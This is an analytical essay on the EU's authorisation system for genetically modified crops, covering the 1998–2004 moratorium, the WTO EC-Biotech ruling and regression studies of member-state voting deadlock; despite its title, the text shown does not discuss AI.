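# The European Union's approval system for genetically modified crops, and whether frontier AI could meet the same deadlock

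## How the EU decides on a genetically modified crop

Nobody may sell or grow a genetically modified crop in the European Union (EU) until the European Commission, the EU's executive, has authorised it. The EU imports large amounts of genetically modified soy and maize, mostly to feed livestock, but its farmers may grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810.

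According to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), imports, essentially of soy, met over 60% of the EU's need for plant protein in 2013. About 90% of those imports came from countries that grew genetically modified varieties on around 90% of their soybean land. European farmers grew MON810 maize on 148,660 hectares that year, 1.5% of the EU's maize land, and 92% of that area was in Spain. *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, puts Spain's share at about 95%.

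Regulators approve crops by the event, which is one specific insertion of genes into a plant. *Authorisation Status of Genetically Modified Plants in the European Community* (2025), a list by the commercial testing laboratory Eurofins, shows 65 approved events in September 2025. Eurofins' *Current approvals of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the EU* (2026) records five new approvals and six that lapsed or were withdrawn up to 23 September 2026, which leaves about 64. Neither list covers "stacks", plants that combine several events through crossing, so the number of authorised products is higher. Only one product is authorised for cultivation. The Commission counts three crops authorised for cultivation since 1990, while the Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework on biosafety* counts two, MON810 in 1998 and a starch potato in 2010. Nobody in the EU has grown the potato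 since 2011.

### The crops and their traits

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is one whose genetic material has been artificially altered to give it a new property (EU Reporter, *Eight things you should know about GMOs*). The main genetically modified crops are maize, soybean, cotton, oilseed rape and sugar beet. Two properties, or traits, account for most of the market, and 17 of the 19 events in the Eurofins list of recent decisions have one or both.

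Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray weedkiller over a growing crop and kill the weeds without killing the crop. Soybean MON 94313, which the Commission authorised for import in September 2026, tolerates four kinds of herbicide, including dicamba and glufosinate, according to ISAAA's *EFSA GMO Panel Finds Herbicide Tolerant Soybean MON 94313 Safe* (2026). Insect-resistant crops make a protein that is toxic to certain insects. The genes usually come from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, hence the name "Bt crops". One example is MON810 maize. The European Commission's draft seed label for it (2016) lists the pests as the European corn borer and the pink borers, whose caterpillars tunnel into maize stalks.

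### Permission to import and permission to grow

An import authorisation allows a company to sell the harvested crop as food or feed, while a cultivation authorisation allows farmers to plant it. The European Commission explains in its guidance to applicants that a company that does not plan to grow the crop in Europe needs to apply only for food and feed use, and that a company that wants both authorisations must apply for them under the same law.

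The gap between 64 and 1 includes both applications that the authorities never resolved and applications that companies never made, so it is not a count of refusals. When an application does not cover cultivation, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which writes the scientific risk assessment, examines the risks of eating the crop and of accidental spills during transport, but not the risks of planting it across a region. A favourable opinion on imports therefore does not settle whether the crop should be approved for cultivation.

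Four laws established the procedure. Directive 90/220, of 1990, set the first common rule requiring consent before a GMO is released into the environment. Its successor, Directive 2001/18, limits each first authorisation to ten years and requires monitoring and public consultation, according to the European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation*. The Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004) reports that authorities had approved 18 GMOs under the two directives by January 2004, some for growing and some only for import or processing.

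Regulation 1829/2003 then created a central procedure for approving food and feed, with EFSA as assessor. The procedure could also cover cultivation if the crop would be used as food or feed. The regulation ended approvals for food or feed alone because, according to its recitals (reproduced in the legal database Lexploria), a product likely to be eaten by both people and animals should meet the criteria for both.

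Regulation 182/2011 changed comitology, the procedure by which committees of member-state representatives vote on the Commission's draft decisions. An Appeal Committee took over the second vote from the Council, where national ministers sit. If the second vote produces no opinion, the Commission "may" now adopt its own proposal, which it was previously required to do.

### One soybean, from dossier to decision

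Soybean MON 94637 went through the whole procedure between 2024 and 2026. It carries two genes for proteins that protect it against certain caterpillars. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1185* (2026), Bayer applied to the competent authority of the Netherlands on 24 January 2024 for permission to sell the soybean as food and feed, but not to grow it. The national authority does little more than receive such an application. According to the Hungarian government's *How does the authorization of GM food and feed occur*, it passes the application to EFSA, which informs the other member states and the Commission and publishes a summary.

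EFSA's scientific panel then assessed the soybean and addressed the questions national authorities had sent in. The panel concluded that the soybean was as safe as its conventional counterpart for people, animals and the environment, in an opinion adopted on 1 July 2025 and published on 23 October. From that point the Commission has three months to put a draft decision to the member states. It may depart from EFSA's view, but it must justify doing so, according to a Commission explanation on EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs.

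The member states first voted on the draft in the Standing Committee, on 27 February 2026. Passing or rejecting a draft there requires a qualified majority, currently at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The vote produced no qualified majority for or against, a result called "no opinion". The Commission then took the draft to the Appeal Committee, where the states sit at a higher level and could have rejected it by qualified majority. On 31 March the result was again no opinion, which left the decision to the Commission alone.

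The European Parliament has no vote in this process, but it may object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. It did so on 29 April by 412 votes to 145, with 11 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). Its resolution, *Genetically modified soybean MON 94637* (European Parliament, 2026), criticises the use of proteins made by microbes instead of by the plant in most of the toxicity studies, and says the applicant measured gene expression in only one country in one year. It also says the Commission should not authorise any GMO without the support of a qualified majority of states.

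Such objections do not bind the Commission, which authorised the soybean for ten years on 2 June 2026. Shipments of the beans must carry the words "not for cultivation". The process took just over 28 months, 21 of them before EFSA published its opinion.

An application under Directive 2001/18 starts with the national authority, which writes the first assessment report. The Commission consults EFSA only if the report is unfavourable or if a member state or the Commission objects on grounds of risk. The application then goes through the same two rounds of voting, and the Commission decides if neither produces a majority. Since 2015, a member state may also exclude its territory from a cultivation authorisation. WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) reports new rules that will treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones.

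MON810 maize, the only genetically modified crop grown in the EU, was authorised in 1998 for ten years. The request for renewal went in on time, in 2007, but the Commission has never decided on the part covering cultivation. Meunier (2024), in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*, writing for an outlet critical of such crops, explains that farmers may still plant it because EU law keeps the old authorisation valid while the request is pending. In 2016 Monsanto, then the owner of MON810, asked for cultivation to be handled separately, as the European Commission noted when it renewed the food and feed permission in 2017. The Commission renewed that permission again in 2024.

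### Science, politics and precaution

The procedure separates risk assessment from risk management. EFSA assesses what harm a crop could do and how likely that harm is. The Commission and the member states, who answer to voters in a way that a scientific panel does not, then decide whether to accept the risk and on what conditions. At this stage the law lets the Commission weigh "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's opinion, so on paper it could refuse a safe crop.

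In practice the European Commission has found very little room to do so. It said in its 2015 review that it had never been able to justify an EU-wide ban on such grounds for a product that EFSA considered safe. Part of the reason is case law, under which the EU's Court of Justice accepts a prior authorisation system only if legitimate reasons justify it and its length, cost and vagueness do not deter applicants. The Commission also reads the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as a duty to decide within a reasonable time. When a vote produces no opinion, the Commission "has little choice but to give the authorization", according to a Commission text in EUbusiness' *GMOs in the EU* (2015).

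The Commission says that most objections member states raise at the political stage reflect national concerns rather than science. But those concerns can hardly change the outcome once EFSA has cleared a product. The MON810 file suggests that the duty to decide is weaker than it sounds, at least for decisions on growing a crop.

The precautionary principle holds that authorities may take protective measures before a risk is scientifically certain. The Maastricht Treaty, in force since 1993, made it a basis of EU environmental policy without defining it. Regulation 178/2002, the general food law that also founded EFSA, defined it for food. Under that law, if an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, authorities may take provisional measures. They must keep these measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable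 time. Directive 2001/18 names the principle, and Regulation 1829/2003 incorporates it through the general principles of food law.

The precautionary principle affects genetically modified crops mainly before anyone votes, because a product stays off the market until the applicant has supplied evidence of its safety. The principle can apply again after approval, when new evidence of risk may justify an emergency measure or a national ban under a safeguard clause. It supports a refusal at the vote less than public argument often assumes, because the version in food law requires an identified possible harm. Where EFSA has found none, anyone who wants to refuse on precautionary grounds must first show that the assessment is incomplete. Parliament argued this about the assessment of MON 94637.

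### Two ways to be wrong

An approval gate is a rule that a product may not be sold or used until a public authority approves it. The authority can make two errors: approving a harmful product or blocking a beneficial one. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard lets through fewer harmful products but blocks more beneficial ones. More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, during which beneficial products remain blocked.

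The second error is harder to see. If an approved food made people ill, there would be patients, a product to recall and an official who had signed the decision, so officials have reason to fear that error. If a farmer loses part of a maize harvest to corn borers because the law does not let him plant a resistant variety, he sees insect damage, and nobody records the loss as an effect of regulation. To measure that effect, an economist has to estimate what would have happened under a different decision, and critics can dispute every assumption in the estimate. A blocked product also generates hardly any of the evidence, good or bad, that it would generate on the market.

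The contrast has limits. Some harms from an approved crop would also be slow and diffuse, such as pests evolving resistance or wild plants gradually disappearing around the fields, and these are hard to trace to a particular approval. The harm from blocking a crop is sometimes visible, because researchers can compare a country that plants it with a neighbour that forbids it. The benefit of a blocked crop also has to be shown, since farmers lose nothing when a product they would not have bought is kept off the market.

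### What would count as gridlock

Gridlock is a decision-making body's lasting failure to say either yes or no, whatever the evidence. This definition deliberately excludes an authority that refuses every application, because that is a restrictive policy, which applicants can challenge in court and voters can change. It also excludes a slow authority that uses the time to obtain missing data and then gives an answer.

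Whether there is a deadlock also depends on which body is meant. The trade news service Feedinfo describes the committee votes as "a deadlock which has become standard procedure". That may be true of the committee, but the Commission then authorises the imports, so the system still produces decisions. For cultivation, the whole system may be deadlocked, including the Commission.

Two patterns would confirm gridlock: votes that stay the same across crops, traits and scientific findings, and applications that remain undecided for years after a favourable EFSA opinion although nobody has asked for more data. Votes that changed with the evidence would count against it, as would formal refusals or proof that companies dropped their applications because they saw no market. Evidence about companies' motives needs care, because a company may also stay away when it expects never to get an answer,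 and gridlock would then be the cause of a short queue of applications.

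## The 1998–2004 moratorium and the WTO ruling on it

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crop. This is called a "de facto moratorium" because no law or formal decision imposed it. The episode is unusually well documented because the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel spent three years on the case.

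### How approvals stopped and restarted

MON810 maize was among the last crops approved, in 1998. Approvals stopped after October that year without an announcement, and the politics behind the halt became public only in June 1999, when environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise Directive 90/220, the law then in force.

Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg issued a joint declaration at that meeting. The Danish site eu.dk reproduces the text in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). The five governments cited the need to tighten the framework for risk assessment, monitoring and labelling, and to restore public confidence. They called on the Commission to propose full rules on labelling and on traceability, the ability to follow a product along the supply chain. They said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until those rules existed.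 In a separate declaration, quoted by the trade publication BioWorld, seven more governments (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) said they would authorise no GMO until it was shown to have no adverse effect on the environment or human health.

The EU was able to pass the legislation that the five member states wanted, but no set of tests could prove that a crop does no harm at all, as the seven's demand literally required.

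Twelve of the fifteen member states had now signed one text or the other. Britain had signed neither, and its environment minister told Parliament that it had not supported a suspension (Hansard, 1999). The ministers collectively declined to declare the formal moratorium that France and Greece wanted. Officials nevertheless expected approvals to stop in practice until new rules took effect, probably in 2002, according to the Brussels newspaper European Voice (1999). Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, told reporters that the arrangement would be a moratorium in practice, although ministers could not legally use the word, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

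The five governments had enough votes to carry out their threat. They held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council at the time, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. But blocking a majority did not reject an application. If the ministers failed to decide, the law required the Commission to adopt its own proposal, so approvals could stop only if the Commission held back too. It did so even though, according to *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, it did not favour a general suspension. In March 2003 the Commission told ministers that 19 applications were pending, ten of them for cultivation, and that it expected no decision before the autumn. Times Higher Education's *Autumn 2003 earliest date for new GMO authorisations* (2003) adds that several governments still opposed any approval before the new rules on labelling and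 traceability became law.

The first approval after the moratorium came in May 2004 and allowed Bt11 sweet maize to be used as food. The ministers had again failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, but this time the Commission approved the maize alone. *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* (Beran, 2005) describes the moratorium as "lifted last year by a legal default".

### Two starting dates

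The three complainants dated the moratorium from October 1998. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, records that the panel dated it from June 1999. The earlier date is when approvals stopped. The American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* notes that the EU approved no genetically modified product between October 1998 and May 2003. The later date is when governments stated in writing that they meant to block approvals.

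A slow procedure or a short queue could explain eight months without an approval, but the declaration makes it much harder to explain the following years that way. June 1999 is therefore the safer start date for a claim about policy, while October 1998 is the right one for counting the time that applicants lost. Lawyers have confused the two dates. Sungjoon Cho's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by ASIL, attributes the October 1998 start to the panel, but the summary in WTO (2006) gives June 1999. The period in the panel's finding ends in August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, but approvals did not resume until the following year.

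### The complaint, the denial and the evidence

The United States and Canada opened the case on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. They challenged the general moratorium, the handling of 27 individual products, and a set of national bans on crops that the EU had already approved. *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, a blog post by the farmers' advocacy group Global Farmer Network, counts nine such bans in six countries. The three countries argued that the EU had stopped applying its approval law, but did not challenge the law itself.

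The EU, which appears in the WTO's documents as the European Communities, categorically denied that a moratorium existed. It also had two fallback arguments. One was that a mere practice, with no formal or informal instrument behind it, is not a "measure" that a WTO panel can judge, according to *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), a paper for the UN's trade and development body. The other was that any moratorium had since ended, leaving the panel nothing to decide. The panel noted that the EU had approved two products in 2004, but replied that it could rule on a measure that existed when the case began, even if the measure had later ended.

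The panel sided with the complainants on the facts. According to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), an entry in a database of environmental law, the panel called the moratorium general because it applied to every application pending in August 2003, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. A case summary from the National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre, describes the five governments' declaration as especially persuasive evidence and also points to the Commission's failure to move applications forward. The five had publicly announced what they would do, and no approval in the next four years went against their announcement. The panel traced the blocked approvals to acts and omissions of the five states, the Commission, or both, and did not have to apportion the blame.

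### What counts as undue delay

The central question in the case was whether the EU had undertaken and completed its approval procedures "without undue delay". Article 8 and Annex C(1)(a) of the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) require this of WTO members. The agreement covers trade restrictions that protect the life or health of people, animals and plants. The EU argued that its approval law also protected the environment, which it considered outside the agreement's scope. The panel read the agreement broadly and rejected the argument.

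No WTO panel had interpreted "undue delay" before. This one took it to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, and it gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. As Oliva and Zarrilli explain the test, an authority may take the time it reasonably needs to determine, with adequate confidence, whether a product meets its health requirements. This is close to the distinction between a slow authority and gridlock. Because the justification for a delay depends on the circumstances of each application, the panel had to go through them one by one.

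Under this test, a long delay was not necessarily undue. An application for a genetically modified potato had been pending for more than seven years, yet the panel held that the complainants had not sufficiently established undue delay. The panel's own report was also delayed. Its chairman moved the expected date of the final report from March 2005 to May 2006 in five steps, and attributed the early postponements to the parties' requests for more time and the search for scientific experts.

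### The EU's reasons and the panel's answers

The EU denied that there was a moratorium, so it could not easily justify one. The panel had to infer part of the justification from the EU's submissions, and it considered two reasons.

One of the EU's justifications for the delays was that its existing law was inadequate and was being rewritten. The panel answered that the EU could not justify a delay by checking products against rules it had not yet adopted, because those rules were not EU requirements. If the EU thought labelling and traceability essential, it could have approved crops on condition that companies provided both. This reasoning is hard to fault as law, but it does not address whether the five governments would have accepted such approvals. They had asked for general rules, and conditions attached to one crop at a time might not have won their votes.

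The other reason was that the science was still developing and called for precaution. The panel accepted that an authority may be cautious, but only within reasonable limits. Otherwise, it said, caution would "swallow the discipline", meaning that the duty to avoid undue delay would have no force. In the panel's view, an authority can still decide on an application when the science is incomplete. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a government take provisional protective measures, provided it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Because a cautious authority could act lawfully in these ways, its doubts did not justify leaving every application unanswered.

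The EU also wanted the panel to read the agreement in light of the precautionary principle, which it regarded as a general principle of international law. The panel considered the principle's legal status unsettled and saw no need to settle it (WTO, *European Communities*, 2006). Oliva and Zarrilli find this reasoning weak, because the panel had conceded that the principle would be relevant if it had the status the EU claimed. The panel also declined to take into account the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms that contains a precautionary clause, because several WTO members, including the complainants, were not parties to it.

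### What the panel found and what it left open

The WTO circulated the 1,087-page report on 29 September 2006. The panel found that the general moratorium had led to undue delay, and that there had also been undue delay in 24 of the 27 product files. The three exceptions add weight to the other findings because they show that the panel did not simply infer a delay in each file from the moratorium.

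The national bans broke a different rule, Article 5.1, which requires a health measure to be based on a risk assessment. All parties agreed that the EU-level assessments counted as risk assessments, and these had favoured the crops. The EU argued that a responsible government may follow a minority scientific view. The panel replied that the minority view must then form part of the risk assessment, and that the EU had not identified one in the assessments at issue. The six governments also could not justify their bans as provisional measures under Article 5.7, because the evidence had been sufficient for an assessment. Oliva and Zarrilli infer that once one authority has assessed a risk, other governments may no longer be able to claim that the evidence is insufficient, however unconvincing they find the assessment.

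The panel did not apply the same scientific test to the moratorium itself. It classed the approval procedures as SPS measures but the moratorium only as a procedural decision to delay, so the articles that require a scientific basis did not apply to the moratorium. In his article for ASIL, Cho objects that the moratorium could just as well count as an application of the approval law. On that reading, the panel would have had to decide whether the moratorium had a scientific basis.

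*From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a blog summary of the interim report, repeats the panel's list of questions it had not examined. The panel did not decide whether genetically modified products are safe, so the ruling does not support the common claim that the WTO found genetically modified crops safe. It also did not decide whether the EU may require approval before a product goes on sale, or whether genetically modified products are "like" their conventional counterparts, which would have mattered for the claim by Canada and Argentina that the EU treated genetically modified products less favourably. The EU first responded that nobody had challenged its authorisation system, as reported in Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs deemed to have been against multilateral trade*. That is correct, but the panel did not endorse the system, since it cannot approve a law that the complainants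 did not challenge.

### After the ruling

The Commission did not appeal, although some member states and campaign groups urged it to. The panel had recommended that the EU bring the moratorium into line with WTO rules "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The EU replied that it had resumed approvals in 2004 and that the recommendation would change nothing in practice.

The three complainants agreed to give the EU until November 2007 to comply, and later until January 2008. Canada and Argentina then repeatedly extended their deadlines, into 2009, while they held technical talks with the EU. Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010, each in return for regular meetings on trade in biotechnology. The United States, by contrast, asked the WTO on 17 January 2008 for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The EU objected on 6 February, which sent the request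 to arbitration, and nine days later the two sides jointly asked the arbitrator to stop work. The United States may revive the request under agreed terms, and USTR still lists the case as pending.

European officials disagreed with American officials and the biotech industry from the start about whether approvals had sped up. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* reports that the Commission pointed to more than 30 approved food and feed products. In a press report reposted by the campaign network Our World Is Not For Sale, European officials claimed more than 30 licences since 2004 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the two approvals the panel counted for that year. American officials replied that about 20 kinds of maize, cotton and soybean were still waiting, some for up to a decade. The industry association EuropaBio argued that a handful of approvals did not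 end a moratorium while most applications remained stuck. It had an interest in saying so, but it reasonably held that the moratorium would be over when all applications were moving towards a final decision.

By that criterion, the moratorium has ended for imports, since the EU resumed authorising them and has continued to do so. It has hardly ended for cultivation, where the EU has granted only one new authorisation since 1998, for the starch potato in 2010.

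The ruling cannot have caused the restart, because it came more than two years later. The complaint of May 2003 may have helped, but the restart also followed the adoption of the labelling and traceability rules that the five governments had demanded in 1999. The complaint and the adoption of the rules were too close together for the dates alone to separate their effects.

### Delay and motive

The panel's record is about as good as evidence of delay gets, because both sides could contest the chronology of every file and the panel accepted the EU's position on some of them. The panel found that all approvals stopped, that five governments had announced the stop in advance, and that checking the products did not explain the delay.

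The record has much weaker evidence of why the governments held up approvals. Under the undue-delay test, a reason matters only if it could justify the delay, so the panel asked whether the EU's reasons would do so and did not need to ask whether they were the real ones. A government could have signed the June 1999 declaration because it distrusted the old safety rules, feared its voters or wanted to shield its farmers from imports, and the applications would have gone unanswered in each case.

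The complainants alleged discrimination and disguised protection under Articles 2.3 and 5.5 of the SPS Agreement, and the panel found no breach of either. This finding does not clear the EU of protectionism, because those articles apply only to SPS measures and the panel had already decided that the moratorium was not one. The five governments' behaviour after 2004 is better evidence of what they wanted. If their real objection was the lack of labelling and traceability rules, they should have started voting for approvals once those rules were in force.

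## What the voting records show

Of the five governments behind the June 1999 declaration, only Denmark began to vote regularly for genetically modified crops after the EU adopted the labelling and traceability rules they had asked for. The first committee vote after that was in December 2003, on Bt11 sweet maize. According to The Scientist's *No lifting of Euro GM ban yet*, Denmark, Greece, France and Luxembourg voted against it and Italy abstained. The voting data in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) imply that up to the end of 2014 Denmark supported about 62% of the drafts in the first committee, France 16%, Italy 8%, Greece 2% and Luxembourg none.

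The new rules were clearly not enough to win these states' votes, but that does not prove that labelling was a pretext. The declaration had also called for restoring public confidence, and elections had since replaced several of the governments.

### How a vote ends in "no opinion"

In January 2017 the Standing Committee voted on whether to renew the permission to grow MON810 maize. The EU then had 28 members, so a qualified majority took at least 16 states with at least 65% of the population. A trade news report, organic-market.info's *EU*, gives the breakdown:

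| Position | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| For | 10 | 47.02% |
| Against | 12 | 30.70% |
| Abstaining | 6 | 22.28% |
| Needed to approve or to reject | 16 | 65% |

The supporters, including Britain, Italy and Spain, were six states and 18 percentage points short of a qualified majority. The opponents, the largest of which were France and Poland, were four states and 34 points short. The result was therefore "no opinion".

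Both thresholds are shares of all the member states, including those that abstain, so an abstention hurts a draft's chances as much as a vote against. If all six abstaining states, of which Germany was by far the largest, had voted for the draft, it would have passed with 69.3% of the population and exactly the 16 states it needed. If Malta alone had still abstained, the draft would have had only 15 states and failed.

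Abstentions don't count toward a rejection either. If the six had all voted against, 18 of the 28 states would have opposed the draft, but they represented only 53% of the population, so the result would still have been "no opinion". A majority of states did oppose the import of cotton GHB119 in the Appeal Committee. Greens/EFA's *GMOs again fail to secure member state support*, a statement by the Green group in the European Parliament, reports 12 states for, 15 against and one abstaining. A rejection needed at least 16 states, so the opponents were one short regardless of their population.

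If a simple majority of states opposes a draft in the first committee, the Commission cannot adopt it at once, as the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains. The Commission can then take the same draft to the Appeal Committee, where a simple majority against it does not block adoption.

Until late 2014 the committees used weighted votes, from 3 for Malta to 29 for each of the four largest states. The European Commission's *Overall voting result on a formal opinion* (2013) records 161 votes in favour of a maize called SmartStax, 116 against and 68 abstaining, with 255 of 345 needed. If every abstaining state had voted in favour, the total would still have been only 229.

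States usually reach the same voting thresholds in other fields, so high thresholds alone do not explain these results. According to the European Commission, committees across all EU policy areas voted 1,946 times in 2012, and only 82 votes, about 4%, ended in "no opinion". In 2014, 46 of 1,908 votes did. The Commission also says that no qualified majority has formed for or against a draft authorising a GMO since the 2003 regulation took effect.

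### What Smart and colleagues found

Smart and colleagues tested whether the votes amounted to gridlock. They took the results from two trade newsletters, AgraFacts and AgraFocus, and found no reliable data for the years before 2003. Their data cover 50 events, with 61 ballots in the Standing Committee and 57 at the second stage, first in the Council and later in the Appeal Committee. The last ballot was in early 2015.

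The paper counts one qualified majority in the 118 ballots, in the first committee's vote on a rice called LLRICE601, which received 256 votes when 255 were needed. This conflicts with the Commission's statement that votes on authorisations "never" produced a qualified majority, unless the rice vote concerned something else. For SmartStax, the paper lists 158 votes in favour, three fewer than the official sheet, and the same 116 against.

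They then ran logistic regressions, which estimate how different factors change the odds that a state votes for a draft. The model has this form:

log-odds of a vote for = constant + state + features of the crop + year

The crop features in the model are the plant, the trait, the intended use, whether the crop combines several traits, and whether the developer is European. A vote in favour counts as one, and a vote against, an abstention or an absence counts as zero. If governments judged each crop on its merits, the model should fit the votes much better with these features than with the states' names alone.

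Adding the other factors made little difference to the model's fit. The authors measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is zero for a model without any explanatory factors and rises as the model predicts votes better. In the first committee, it rose from 0.45 with only the states in the model to 0.49 with everything included. At the second stage, it rose from 0.44 to 0.47. The states differed widely. The coefficients imply that Britain voted for 93% of drafts in the first committee, Germany for 41% and Poland for 3%. Austria never voted for a crop at either stage.

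Herbicide-tolerant crops drew about as much support as insect-resistant ones, and European developers about as much as foreign ones. The type of plant mattered somewhat more. Oilseed rape drew weaker support, and a carnation with altered petal colour drew the strongest support at the second stage. In an analysis of only the 15 older member states, the states' identities gave a pseudo-R² of 0.29, and the other factors added nine points. Crop features therefore played a more noticeable role among the older members than in the EU as a whole.

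In the first committee, the odds of a vote in favour were roughly a sixth as high for cultivation applications as for food or feed applications, a statistically significant difference. The paper found no such effect at the second stage, but only about 2% of the votes there were on cultivation. The abstract's statement that crop use has "no apparent role" in the votes is therefore too strong.

Support also grew slightly. With all factors included, the odds of a vote in favour rose by about 7% a year in the first committee and 13% at the second stage. Smart and colleagues describe a persistent but slightly weakening gridlock and do not expect the trend to produce a qualified majority. Part of the increase may come from a few states changing sides. Spain, for example, withheld support in most ballots before 2007 and then became a consistent supporter.

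The smallest group of states that could have changed a result can be found by subtracting the votes for the draft from the threshold, then adding the states that did not support it, largest first, until the gap closes. Oilseed rape MON 88302 received 140 votes in October 2014, 120 short of the 260 required. France, Germany, Italy and Poland together held 114, so the draft would have needed all four and one more state, such as Greece or Hungary. By this method, France and Poland were each among the missing supporters in 35 of 36 first-committee ballots between 2007 and mid-2013, Italy in 32 and Germany in 17. Large states appear more often by design, because the method adds them first.

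The population rule that replaced weighted votes gave the largest states even more power. Under the new rule, any four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a majority. Germany, France and Italy had 40.7%, so they needed only one more state to do so.

### What the regression cannot show

The regression shows which states withhold support but not why. A state's identity in the model stands for everything about it that stays constant, such as public opinion and the structure of its farms. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, try to separate these influences. A state's identity would also capture a constant scientific objection. A government that sincerely thought EFSA's feeding studies were too short would vote against every crop EFSA had assessed that way, and its voting record would look the same as that of a government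 that opposed every crop to please its voters.

Governments give both scientific and political reasons for opposing approvals or abstaining. The European Commission's *Summary Report of the Appeal Committee* (2015) lists the reasons given in the November 2015 votes on two kinds of maize. They include "political reasons", "negative public opinion" and "no agreed national position", but also an insufficient risk assessment and, for one of the crops, the lack of a 90-day toxicity study. The report does not identify which state gave which reason, so the scientific objections could have come from a few states or from most of them.

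The regression counts abstentions as opposition. This coding suits the question of why drafts fail, because only votes in favour count towards approval. It is a less accurate measure of what governments want, because a coalition that abstains with "no agreed national position" is coded as zero, the same as Austria's opposition.

The data also include no votes on crops that EFSA had found unsafe, because drafts reached the committees after a favourable EFSA opinion. The study therefore supports one part of the test for gridlock, that votes stay much the same across crops and traits, but it cannot show that they would stay the same regardless of the scientific findings.

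The number of ballots also overstates the amount of evidence, because states often voted on related crops together. For example, two kinds of oilseed rape and the cross between them all received 102 votes for and 151 against. The votes also don't show how governments would behave if their votes decided the outcome. A minister who expects the Commission to authorise an import anyway can respond to demands at home by voting against it, without having to find replacement feed for the country's livestock.

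### Imports approved, cultivation left undecided

Because the Commission authorises imports after a "no opinion", the votes on them add time to the procedure but do not override EFSA. Most cultivation applications have stayed undecided, and support for growing crops has fallen, in contrast to the slight rise across all votes. The European Commission gives these results:

| Year | Crop | For | Against | Abstaining |
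|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2007 | Amflora potato | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 2009 | Maize 1507 and Bt11 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 2014 | Maize 1507 | 5 | 19 | 4 |

Only the first of these votes reached a qualified majority. In 2013 the EU's courts annulled the authorisation of Amflora, the starch potato, over procedural mistakes, as the campaign site GMWatch notes.

Maize 1507 tolerates the herbicide glufosinate and makes a protein that kills corn borers. The American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred applied in 2001 for permission to have it grown in the EU, and EFSA gave its first favourable opinion in 2005. Some of the delay that followed was about science. According to *EU Adventures of Herculex*, a study named after the crop's trade name, national authorities pressed EFSA to include monitoring and mitigation in its assessment because they were concerned about harm to non-target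 organisms, the species that the maize is not meant to kill. EFSA acknowledged gaps in knowledge but at first thought that judging whether the company's monitoring plan was adequate was outside its remit. These years are not clear evidence of gridlock, because the authorities were still asking for information.

The Commission's delay after the 2009 committee vote is harder to defend. The rules at the time required it to send its proposal to the Council after a "no opinion", and it did not. Pioneer took the Commission to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, which ruled in September 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission then sent the proposal to the Council.

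On 11 February 2014, 19 of the 28 states opposed authorising the maize in a vote that the Commission describes as informal. They needed 260 of the 352 weighted votes to reject it and fell short, so the other nine states must have held at least 93. Greens/EFA's *GM maize authorisation* (2014) called on the Commission to withdraw the proposal, saying that it had "no democratic mandate" and that nobody had properly assessed the risks to pollinators and soil organisms.

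The older procedure still obliged the Commission to adopt its proposal, but the Commission neither adopted nor withdrew it. The company had won in court, but the ruling only forced the Commission to take the next step in the procedure, and the application then stalled at the step after that. In April 2015, when maize 1507 was still waiting for a decision, the Commission wrote that it was not permitted to put decisions on authorisations "indefinitely on hold".

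### The complaint that crops are approved without support

The European Parliament and the Greens have the opposite complaint, that the Commission authorises imports without the member states' support. Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting* counts 36 resolutions against authorisations since December 2015: 32 on importing crops, three on growing maize and one on importing a carnation. The member states had failed to reach a qualified majority in 34 of these cases, and the Commission had gone on to authorise 24 of the products. The Greens also accuse national governments of letting the Commission take the blame at home for unpopular decisions.

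Parliament continued to object after that count. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603* (2025) refers to 91 earlier resolutions, of which 36 came in the 2014–2019 term, 38 in the next and 17 since. It calls the approval of crops without a qualified majority a "persistent democratic deficit". Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 December 2025 by 479 votes to 173, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission Implementing Decision* (2025).

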